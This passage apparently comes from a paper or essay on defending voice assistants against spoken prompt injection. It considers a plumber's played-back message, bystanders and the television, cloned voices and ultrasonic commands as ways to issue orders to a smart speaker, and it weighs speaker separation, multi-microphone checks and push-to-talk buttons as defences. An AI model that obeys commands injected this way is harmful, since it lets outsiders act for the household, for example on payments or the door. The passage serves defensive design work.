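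If the adult instead plays the message on her phone beside the kitchen speaker, an audio-language model receives her request and the plumber's words as one signal, before software can label either. Labelling the whole signal as trusted would let the plumber give orders, but labelling it as untrusted would block the adult's request too.

Separate audio streams could restore the boundary, and some dialogue models already use more than one stream. Moshi keeps the user's speech apart from its own, and Xu and colleagues mention other models with a separate stream for planning and tool calls. These designs make conversation smoother or actions easier to inspect. But Moshi's incoming stream still carries everything the microphone picks up, including visitors and the television.

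Assigning a stream to each speaker is harder, and the evidence is mixed. Liu and colleagues' voice-splitting defence stopped many injected commands but also blocked many harmless requests in a busy room. Lin and colleagues' model for smart glasses distinguished requests from side talk better with a second microphone signal. The cascade that Zhan and colleagues tested separated the voices but still often failed to withhold what bystanders had said.

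These experiments did not check whether the label on a separated voice stays correct all the way to a payment. A one-word error could matter, for example if a guest's "hundred" ended up in the adult's stream. The system would still need the voice checks, because a cloned voice playing alone would get its own clean stream.

A device with several microphones can also detect ultrasonic commands. EarArray does this by comparing how much the signal weakens between microphones. A check like this could lower the assurance level of a command that didn't arrive as ordinary speech.

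A simpler remedy is to give requests their own microphone. The adult could hold down a button on her phone or a remote control while speaking, and the software would treat everything from the kitchen microphone as content. The phone might still pick up a loud television, but her voice would be much closer and the button would show that she meant to give an order. She could no longer call across the room while her hands were busy, so a household might require the button only for messages, payments and the door.
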